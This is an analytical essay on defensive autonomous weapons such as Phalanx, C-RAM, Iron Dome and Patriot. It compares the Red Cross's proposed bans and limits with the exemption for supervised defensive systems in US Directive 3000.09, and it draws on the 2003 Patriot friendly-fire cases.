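# Defensive autonomous weapons in Red Cross positions, the CCW talks and US Directive 3000.09

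## How automatic defences against rockets and missiles work, and what their operators do

Defensive autonomous weapons are guns and interceptor missiles that detect, select and fire on incoming rockets, shells and missiles by themselves while a person watches. Warships have carried them since the 1980s, and armies now use land-based versions to protect camps and towns. In automatic operation they fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many critics who want to ban or tightly restrict autonomous weapons still tolerate these defensive systems, and their reasons matter for any general rule.

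The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. Its latest version is from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

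In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, explained why it tolerates automatic defences against rockets and missiles. Its reasons, quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), were that these systems work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. The Campaign concluded that they seemed to stay within "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much say people must keep over the use of force. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems, think this conclusion is far too generous because they believe operators now play almost no part in particular targeting decisions. The disagreement depends largely on what the machine and the person each do in the seconds before a shot.

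### Phalanx at sea and on land

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that fires at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. Navies saw the need for such a gun in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The US Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and first installed it for service on the USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021).

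The crew set the gun to automatic or manual from a control panel, and may do so long before any missile appears. In automatic mode, the radar searches for contacts and passes them to the computer, which uses their movement to assess whether they threaten the ship. The radar then tracks the target closely enough to aim the gun. Against missiles and aircraft, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds in continuous fire. The radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the target, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The last step is a check on whether the burst has destroyed the target, which the Navy calls kill assessment.

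An operator can stop the engagement at any point in this sequence with a manual override. In manual mode, the computer carries out the same steps up to firing, then recommends fire, and the operator shoots.

Phalanx involves a person more for some kinds of target than for others. Block 1B, the version that entered service in 1999, added a camera-like sensor for small fast boats, helicopters and drones. An archived U.S. Navy fact file describes the engagement of missiles and aircraft as automatic, but the Block 1B function against boats and helicopters as "man-in-the-loop". So the Navy kept a person more involved in firing where a target was more likely to carry people or to turn out to be harmless, though the "aircraft" that Phalanx engages automatically can have people in them too.

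The land version of the Phalanx gun was developed for the war in Iraq, where insurgents fired mortars and rockets at military bases. The US-led command there issued an urgent request in June 2004, and the first one reached a base in Iraq in May 2005, according to the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. C-RAM is the whole system, which includes the gun, several radars, a command computer and loudspeakers.

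The radars detect a round in flight and the computer predicts where it will land, which gives people near that spot a few seconds to take cover. Meanwhile, the computer works out whether the gun may fire. It constantly receives updated flight paths for civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set "engagement zones", the only parts of the sky in which the gun will shoot. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff explained this at the meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). According to Kenney's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (2012), a human operator certifies the target. The gun then fires hundreds of rounds at it. Bullets that miss explode in the air to reduce injuries on the ground.

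C-RAM's early record was useful but modest. Rider (2008) reported for the US Army in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* that the system made its first intercept in March 2006 and its hundredth in March 2008, by which time it had given more than 1,500 local warnings. Dividing intercepts by warnings would not give a success rate, because many bases had the warning equipment but no gun. In 2006 such bases outnumbered those with guns by seven to one. Rider also quotes the programme's director saying that the system had automatically aborted other possible engagements because its bullets might have endangered friendly aircraft. In those cases the software and the limits people had built into it stopped the system from firing, and no operator had to step in.

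### Iron Dome, and who approves the launch

Israel's Iron Dome does the same job over a much larger area, using guided missiles instead of bullets. A battery has a radar, a battle management centre and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors, and can engage targets up to 70 kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*.

An unguided rocket follows a path that the battle management computer can calculate soon after launch, so the system can select which rockets to intercept. The computer projects each rocket's impact point and compares it with a map of protected areas. To save interceptors, the system does not fire at rockets headed for open fields or the sea. If a rocket threatens a protected area, the computer checks more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, as Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes, and looks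 for the best match of interceptor and launcher that avoids no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.

Rafael, which makes Iron Dome, reports more than 10,000 combat intercepts and a success rate above 90%, in a statement carried by EDR Magazine's *Rafael marks 15 Years since Iron Dome’s first operational intercept* (2026). For the eight-day conflict of November 2012, however, the Israeli military counted over 400 interceptions out of more than 800 rockets fired. The two figures are compatible if Rafael's percentage covers only the rockets that Iron Dome tried to hit, since many of the others in 2012 fell in open country.

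Public accounts disagree about whether a soldier approves each launch. In the first interception, on 7 April 2011, the computer showed a rocket heading for the city of Ashkelon, and the operators had to decide whether to respond before they launched, according to Rafael's text in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Iron Dome’s current capabilities are light years beyond its original design* (2021). Defense Update likewise describes a computer that submits a firing plan for approval and an operator who can approve it, pick another plan or override it. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today that crews "must decide in a flash" which rockets to take down, and the magazine reported that soldiers always have the final decision.

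By contrast, Raviv (2018), in *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be*, writes that Iron Dome's designers took people out of the launch decision to save time. Short-range rockets and mortars from Gaza would leave less than fifteen seconds to respond, so an automated system would make the choice while five soldiers monitored it from a trailer. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, also classed Iron Dome as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. The Israeli military's own portrait of a battery, *Clear Skies Ahead* (IDF, 2017), shows the commander in the command centre tracking the interceptor towards its target, but does not say who authorised the launch.

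Both versions could be true at different times. Air defence systems generally have a manual and an automatic mode, and a rocket fired from farther away gives operators more time to decide than a mortar bomb fired from just across the border. But none of these accounts describes Iron Dome crews switching between modes, so this is a guess. The manufacturer and the soldiers know the system best, but they also have reason to stress human responsibility.

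### Selecting, approving, stopping

The operator's role determines what kind of weapon Iron Dome is. The operator may select each target and leave the weapon only to carry out the attack. The computer may instead select the target but hold fire until the operator approves, or it may both select the target and fire, in which case the operator can only stop it.

US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous, or "in the loop", if it engages only targets an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous but supervised, or "on the loop", if it selects and engages targets by itself while an operator can halt it. Weapons that need an operator's approval for each shot are harder to classify, because a soldier who accepts the computer's proposal could be said either to have selected that rocket or merely not to have objected. In the same study, Bode and Watts place such approval "on the loop" in their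 five-level scale of control but "in the loop" in their outline of a typical engagement.

If soldiers approve every Iron Dome launch, a person intervenes between activation and the use of force. In that mode, the system falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the United States could reasonably call it semi-autonomous. If Raviv is right, Iron Dome is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC and US definitions, with five soldiers supervising it.

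People also disagree about how to classify C-RAM, even where they agree on the facts. Hall called it semi-autonomous, and stressed that the commander decides when to activate it, watches it work and can switch it off. The ICRC's background paper for the same meeting lists it among weapons that select and attack without further human intervention once activated. The ICRC does not count turning the weapon on as intervening in the attack. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College argued at the meeting that if a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine finds and hits exactly that, then the person selected the target. This argument supports Hall's view. It is persuasive for a mortar bomb on course for a base, but weakens as the description of the target gets broader, because any autonomous weapon attacks some class of things that a person has specified beforehand.

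Official language can blur the distinction further. A British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament in 2014 that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a later parliamentary inquiry, describes a gun that in automatic mode engages missiles without immediate human supervision. The two statements conflict if the minister meant that a human authorises each burst, but not if he meant the order that puts the gun into automatic mode.

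### Why speed is the main argument for autonomy

The US Navy built close-in weapons to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*).

Suppose a ship's radar begins to track a missile at 6 kilometres and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 15 seconds to travel between those two points, then spends 5 seconds under fire before it reaches the ship. At 900 metres per second, those times fall to 5 seconds and about 1.7 seconds. A gun with Phalanx's rate of fire would shoot roughly 375 rounds at the slower missile and 125 at the faster one.

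Suppose an operator needs 4 seconds to read the display, judge the contact and press a button. That leaves 11 seconds to spare against the slow missile but only 1 against the fast one. If two fast missiles arrive together, an operator who takes them in turn needs 8 seconds and has 5. If a person had to approve every shot, either the second missile would pass through the gun's field of fire untouched or the operator would approve both shots without looking. Automation removes this delay, which is a strong argument for it. The argument is stronger for these weapons than for most because the attacker sets the timing and the defender cannot wait.

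An operator who needs 4 seconds to notice a mistake cannot stop a burst that lasts 1.7 seconds. Bode and Watts argue more generally that at machine speed, a requirement for approval can in practice become a brief chance to veto. Participants at the ICRC's 2016 meeting asked whether C-RAM left time for human intervention. A speaker replied that the system operated only for limited periods and that no one had reported a "collateral-damage" incident in the previous 11 years. Limiting the periods of operation reduces the occasions for error but does not give operators longer to react. If that safety record is as good as it sounds, it may owe much to decisions people made beforehand about when to switch the system on and where it could fire.

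Defensive fire carries the same legal duties as any other attack, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as violence against an enemy, whether in offence or defence. Every strike by an autonomous weapon must therefore comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* concludes, and people must judge whether it does. They must direct attacks only at military targets (distinction), refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions).

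## The Red Cross position: no exemption for defence, but limits modelled on it

The ICRC (2021) published its position on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021. It uses the usual definition, weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The ICRC stresses that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, because the weapon fires whenever its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description of what to hit. People can hardly judge a strike in advance without knowing what the weapon will hit, and this difficulty is central to the ICRC's position.

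Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition because the officer who switches it on expects it to fire at missiles but does not know which ones, when, or from where. C-RAM also fits it when the gun fires without someone approving each target. The ICRC's first example of autonomous weapons in use is air defence on warships and at military bases. The ICRC is less strict in one place, where it counts the power to "authorize" among the ways operators supervise autonomous weapons, although a gun that needs approval for every shot falls outside its definition.

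Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, presented the position in an online speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He cited the defence of warships against incoming missiles as an example of how autonomous weapons were already being used. He did not name a weapon, but Defense One's reporter added the example of Phalanx in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*. Later in the speech, Maurer mentioned incoming missiles and tanks as targets that autonomous weapons might still attack under new rules.

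### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its view every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, because the user never knows the exact target, so the scope of the ban depends on how much unpredictability states accept. The ICRC's clearest case is a weapon whose users could not reasonably anticipate what would set it off. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One that he expected arguments over what counts as "unpredictable".

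The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. A soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC later pointed out that a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoot. The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies.

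All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. In June 2026 the ICRC wrote that it wanted to keep only the worst autonomous weapons out of use, not to outlaw them all.

These rules apply to defensive and offensive weapons alike, whereas US policy exempts some supervised defensive systems from a review. For example, the ICRC would ban an autonomous sentry gun because it fires at people, even though it would protect a base just as C-RAM does. Some borders and military bases have remote-controlled sentry guns that pick out human targets by themselves but, as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, fire only when a user authorises it. Companies had already offered versions that need no authorisation.

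### The practice behind each limit

The ICRC takes its limits for the remaining weapons from the way armed forces already use them.

Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against projectiles, military radars and warships. These are military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, so their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike. By contrast, a civilian truck that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by noon, and an identical truck nearby may never have carried troops. The ICRC therefore suggests allowing only military objectives by nature as targets.

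Most of these weapons are in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many stay in one place. The shorter the time and the smaller the area, the better the user can anticipate what might come into range. The ICRC therefore proposes limits on duration, area and scale (including the number of strikes), but gives no figures. A cap on strikes would be awkward for defence, because the attacker decides how many rockets to fire and a gun that had reached its cap could not engage the rest.

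The proposed limit on situations of use would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's models for this limit are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, fenced military compounds and air exclusion zones.

The last limit is supervision. Almost all present systems have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, and the ICRC would require effective supervision and timely intervention. In the December 2025 edition of its legal paper, the ICRC words this more cautiously. Users must be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they cannot, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or disables it. This wording more easily allows guns whose bursts are over before an operator can react. But the ICRC also argues that if another feasible weapon would leave time to intervene and so reduce civilian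 harm, the law may require the commander to use it. There is probably no such alternative against a fast missile, but there might be against a slow drone.

### One C-RAM battery under changed conditions

A C-RAM battery at an isolated desert base would comply with both bans and all four limits under these conditions. It fires only at objects that move like rockets or mortar bombs, and it runs for an hour or two when an attack seems likely. No civilians live nearby, the command has closed the airspace, and an operator watches with a stop button within reach.

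If the same weapon fired over a city, the targets, hours and operator would be unchanged, but it would not meet the limit on situations of use, because fragments of bullets and rockets would fall where civilians live. Iron Dome would not meet that limit over Ashkelon either if it fired without a soldier's approval, even though it protects the people underneath. Existing law is more flexible, since the proportionality rule lets a commander accept some expected civilian harm. The ICRC's 2021 wording also left some flexibility, because it proposed limits "such as" keeping the weapons away from civilians. The December 2025 edition replaced "such as" with "namely", which reads as a firm rule. If states adopted it literally, they could defend towns only with systems in which a person approves each launch.

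Even in the desert, the battery would not meet the same limit if airliners flew overhead, because civilians would be present in the airspace. C-RAM's software blocks fire near known aircraft, but the ICRC does not accept that a technical feature alone fulfils the duty to take precautions.

If they are enemy fighter jets, and the army has widened the target profile to include them, the attack still meets the limit on targets, because the ICRC lists fighter jets among military objectives by nature. The proposed ban on attacking people probably does not apply, because the profile describes the aircraft and not its pilot, though the pilot may well die. In earlier work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in a footnote to its 2021 paper, the ICRC acknowledged that attacks on crewed aircraft and vehicles could raise the same ethical concerns as attacks on people, but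 its proposed rules largely leave those concerns unaddressed.

If the crew instead leaves the battery switched on and unattended for weeks, it breaks the limits on both duration and supervision. Suppose the chance of an unannounced civilian aircraft straying into range is one in a thousand in any hour. That chance grows from about 0.2% over two hours to about 40% over three weeks. Even with the same gun and target profile, the commander who switched it on can no longer be confident about what will come into range.

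If the battery's software kept learning in use and revised what counts as a rocket, none of the four limits would cover it. The battery would fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the user could not know what would trigger it. A target profile that engineers built with machine learning but froze before deployment is a harder case. The ICRC worries that people cannot explain how such software works, but its test is whether they can sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects. Extensive testing might make those effects predictable without making them explainable.

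### Warnings that the limits are loosening

In October 2025 the ICRC again described how armed forces restrict their use of missile defences, and conceded that these limits do not settle every humanitarian, ethical and legal concern. It then listed trends that could erode the limits: armed forces were bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, widening the range of targets and situations, and developing "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In a summary added to the December 2025 edition, the ICRC warned of a trend towards "loosening the constraints on where, and against what" armed forces may use autonomous weapons. These constraints do most to keep civilians out of danger.

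The limit on attacking people still seemed to be respected in August 2026. A Reuters report that month, published by The Standard as *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, said there was no known use of fully autonomous weapons against human targets. It gave anti-missile systems on warships as an example of such weapons in use.

That month the ICRC also found that its limit on targets was no longer in the draft before the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed one clause to restrict the weapons to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts had done, and another to ban those that target people. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. Under the draft, only the general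 law of war would protect that bus from an autonomous weapon.

On 18 November 2026, during a CCW review conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once if people were to keep "meaningful human control" over force. The conference ended three days later without launching treaty negotiations, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, then took the issue to the UN Security Council on 24 November, arguing in *No weapon, technology or method of war...* (Spoljaric, 2026) that people must keep control over how wars are fought.

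### Does present practice justify the rules?

Armed forces may have kept to these limits only because their technology was poor. Perhaps Phalanx fires at fast-approaching objects because its designers could not make it recognise much else, and perhaps crews watch it because navies did not trust the computer. In that case, present practice is weak evidence of what the law needs to require, and a treaty that copied it would bind armies to limits set by 1980s technology. The ICRC attributes the limits partly to military convenience and partly to humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons.

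Defense One reported that General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, doubted in January 2021 that any human could keep up with a drone swarm. He was talking about defence, so as threats change, the requirement for human supervision may become impractical even for the accepted defensive uses.

The history of mines also counts against the idea that existing practice alone can justify a rule. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and armies used them far less carefully than missile defences, with terrible results for civilians. If practice were enough, careless mine-laying would count as much as careful missile defence, so the ICRC needs some other standard for choosing which practice to copy.

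The ICRC's standard is whether users can foresee and limit the weapon's effects. It treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal judgement. At that point, the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike over the whole area and period will be lawful, whatever triggers it. The commander can make that judgement only if few things can vary, and the limits on targets, time, area and civilian presence each reduce that variation.

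This argument is a good response to the objection that the limits merely reflect old technology. Even with a better sensor, a commander cannot know on Monday who will drive past on Friday. But the argument supports tight limits in combination better than it supports each limit separately. A weapon that responds only to mortar bombs might run for a week with less risk to civilians than one that targets trucks for an hour. A commander could also foresee fairly well what C-RAM would do over a city, so the strict rule on civilian presence needs a further argument. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, and it wants new rules that go beyond that law where necessary.

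The answer also depends on how much of the checking people may leave to the machine. If a weapon could reliably confirm, when it fired, that a truck still carried troops, its user could foresee that it would hit only lawful targets, and unpredictability would no longer be a reason to forbid it. The ICRC thinks the clues to whether a target is lawful are too varied for any general target profile to capture. That is plausible for trucks and even more so for people, but it is a judgement about what machines can do and could become outdated.

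The ICRC goes too far when it claims that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law than weapons with which a person chooses each target. When a mortar bomb is seconds from hitting a base, a person would choose the same target as an autonomous weapon, but might not have time to do so.

Present practice supports the ICRC in a more modest way, by showing that armed forces can keep to most of these limits and still find the weapons useful. A treaty would therefore restrict their current operations little. The ICRC compares this with blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had fielded them, so that no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. This argument weakens as more armies come to depend on autonomous weapons outside the limits.

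## The US position: supervised defence is exempt from senior review

The ICRC would limit what autonomous weapons attack, where, and for how long, whereas the United States leaves those choices mostly to its own officials and regulates how they make them. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before troops receive it. Supervised defences such as Phalanx and C-RAM do not need this review if they meet certain conditions.

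Three officials decide at each stage. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer). Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

The senior reviewers check whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US prefers to "human control". They also check whether the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, whether its testing is realistic, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon must go through both stages of review again if its software, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

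### Which defensive weapons qualify

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. One is semi-autonomous weapons, and another is weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Neither has much to do with guns and interceptors that fire by themselves. The other two groups are supervised defensive weapons, and the main one covers those that protect places and vehicles with people in them.

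To qualify for that main exemption, a weapon must be "operator-supervised". Its design must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. The weapon may select and engage only "materiel targets". "Materiel" is the Pentagon's general word for military equipment, which includes incoming missiles but not soldiers.

The weapon must also serve "local defense" and intercept attacks that are "time-critical" or that saturate the defence. The directive defines neither term. A fast missile is surely time-critical, and a barrage of slow drones could saturate a crew. A single slow drone is a less clear case, because if the operator has two minutes to decide, there is little reason for the weapon to fire by itself.

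Finally, the weapon must protect an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with personnel on board.

Phalanx on a crewed warship meets all these conditions when it fires at missiles, and so does C-RAM at an occupied base. A loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers far behind the front does not meet them, even if destroying a launcher would prevent the next barrage. The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same gun can be exempt for one use but not another. If a commander wanted C-RAM to fire automatically at people climbing the base fence, senior officials would have to approve it first.

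A military service might instead try to avoid the review by calling its weapon semi-autonomous. Brian Hall of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave C-RAM that label. But the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select individual targets or "specific target groups", and a definition added in 2023 makes the label harder to justify by excluding general classes, such as a particular model of tank. By the same reasoning, an officer who sets a gun to fire at mortar bombs has not yet selected a target, so C-RAM in automatic mode needs the defensive exemption to avoid review.

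### What exempt weapons still owe

The exemption removes only the need for senior officials' approval. Engineers must still verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The design must allow appropriate human judgment, and the military service must certify that operators are trained to exercise it. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Lawyers must review every purchase or modification for consistency with the law of war and other applicable law.

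The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that the department's purchasing rules require a written finding that the exemption applies. Officials should record this finding before development and again before fielding. The directive does not specify who makes the finding. A service that is unsure can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice but does not have to, so the organisation that wants the weapon may well decide for itself whether the exemption applies. Outsiders have little chance to check that decision. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

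Once an exempt weapon is in service, regional and functional commanders may not use it outside the conditions of the exemption, or modify it to work outside them, without the senior approval from which it was exempt.

These duties preserve most of the substance of the senior review. For weapons that need the review, senior officials must verify before development that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". No equally explicit rule applies to exempt weapons, although the legal review and the tests for unintended engagements address much of the same concern. The omission is odd for air defence, because airliners and friendly aircraft may be flying near the target.

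The services may not meet every remaining duty either. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that a congressional watchdog found the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The finding concerns AI projects in general, not exempt defences in particular, but exempt weapons that use AI must still comply with the department's AI principles.

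### How the exemption grew between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a narrower exemption for supervised defence.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any targets except humans | Materiel targets |
| Defence of crewed platforms | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
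| Defence of occupied installations | Static defence | Static defence, including by weapons located elsewhere |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
| Waiver of senior review for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause |

The new wording on targets changes little for missile defence. Under both versions, an exempt weapon may not select a person as its target but may select a crewed aircraft. The change from "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" matters even less, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

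Allowing networked defence is a bigger change. In 2012 a weapon that defended a ship had to be on that ship to qualify for the exemption. Now a launcher on one ship can protect another, and a battery some distance away can protect a base. This suits interceptors that cover a wide area, but it loosens the meaning of "local", for which the directive gives no distance. The weapon's supervisors may also no longer be close enough to see what is happening around it or to cut its power if the controls fail.

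The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is the broadest. It omits both "local defense" and the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The omission looks deliberate, because the directive's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review also leaves out that condition. For example, a crewed speedboat slowly approaching an uncrewed patrol boat could count as a materiel target. A supervised gun protecting the patrol boat could then engage the speedboat by itself, without any senior official having considered such a use. By contrast, the US Navy kept a person in the loop for firing at boats with Phalanx.

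In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 clause has no such exclusion, but it covers only the rules on senior review, and a separate paragraph requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. A waiver could therefore free the top officials from confirming that the legal review is complete, but the service would still have to do one.

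### The case for the exemption and the case against

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the exemptions cover uses of autonomy the military already knew well, while the review is meant for new ones. In 2015 he and Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 revision, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons for use where attacks could come too fast for people to handle one by one. By Scharre's reasoning, there is little point in asking three senior Pentagon officials to review a kind of gun that has guarded ships since 1980.

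That is a good argument for exempting Phalanx, but a weaker one for the 2023 additions, because armed forces did not have comparable decades of experience with automatic guns that protect uncrewed boats. The need to respond quickly cannot justify that part of the exemption either, because the text does not require the attack to be fast. And a commander defending an empty boat weighs the risk of a mistaken shot against the loss of property rather than the lives of a crew.

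Senior review takes place before a weapon is developed and again before it is fielded, so it delays the weapon's arrival but does not slow its use in battle. The waiver already deals with urgent cases. These two points answer the objection that uncrewed vessels are likely to be early targets in a war, and that an adversary could easily disable them if each defensive weapon had to wait for top-level approval.

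Human Rights Watch (2023), which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, found that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy, and called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems these weapons raise. It also pointed out that the directive is valid only for a limited period.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said he and his colleagues had drafted the current version of the directive to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. This answers part of the objection, since armies do not want guns that shoot down their own aircraft. But reliability does not settle who is accountable for a mistake, or whether a machine should be allowed to select a target with people inside. Horowitz also favours a law that would put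 human decisions at the centre of the use of force, so he is close to his critics in wanting something firmer than a Pentagon policy.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Like Phalanx, it has a manual mode and a supervised automatic one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

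On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

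The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without its normal data links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the jet had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book, a commander had told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, not an order to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired at what it had classified as a missile.

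In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in about a month while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, a misclassification was likely even if the error rate was low. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

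The operators in both cases may have been able to stop the engagement before it caused "unacceptable levels of damage", but they lacked information they needed. The crew in Kuwait had a minute and could have held fire. The British board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew had no other information to check the computer's classification against, and if it had been right, waiting could have killed them. A person ordered that launch, so the Tornado case is also a reason not to expect too much from a rule that someone must approve every shot. In the F/A-18 case, if Scharre's account is right, the operators could have kept the launchers on standby but did not realise that the system was about to fire.

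Patriot would still have met the directive's definition of supervision, which depends on what the design lets operators do, not on whether they know enough to do it in time. Another rule deals more directly with what operators understand. Since 2023 it has required the controls of all autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, to be readily understandable, for example by showing clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The 2012 text also asked for understandable controls but did not give that example. Clearer controls might have saved White, but they would have done less for the Tornado crew, because the operators in Kuwait knew they were launching and were wrong about the target.

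A restriction to materiel targets would not have protected any of the three men either. Jets are materiel, and in both cases the system mistook the jet for a missile. The restriction rules out weapons that target people as such. The safety of people inside a vehicle or aircraft depends on correct identification and on where the commander lets the weapon fire.

Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption if the Army proposed it today as an automatic defence of bases against ballistic missiles. Senior officials would have no duty to ask about the risk to friendly aircraft. A senior review might not have prevented the 2003 deaths, since the missing data links and the jet's failed equipment were problems of that deployment. But a review of design and training could find criteria that are too broad and training that encourages too much trust.

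### Changes since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a yearly review of the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available.

The memorandum does not mention the exemption, and its general aims could support either a wider or a narrower one. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI, and senior review could count as such a barrier. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the directive's idea of supervision. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need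 an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions and wrote that there is still no agreement on them.

Confusion about the existing policy extends to the Pentagon. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If that means a person selects or approves each target, the directive does not require it, since it lets the military field autonomous weapons. A new version that required approval of each shot would defeat the purpose of the defensive exemption, because Phalanx could no longer fire automatically at a missile.

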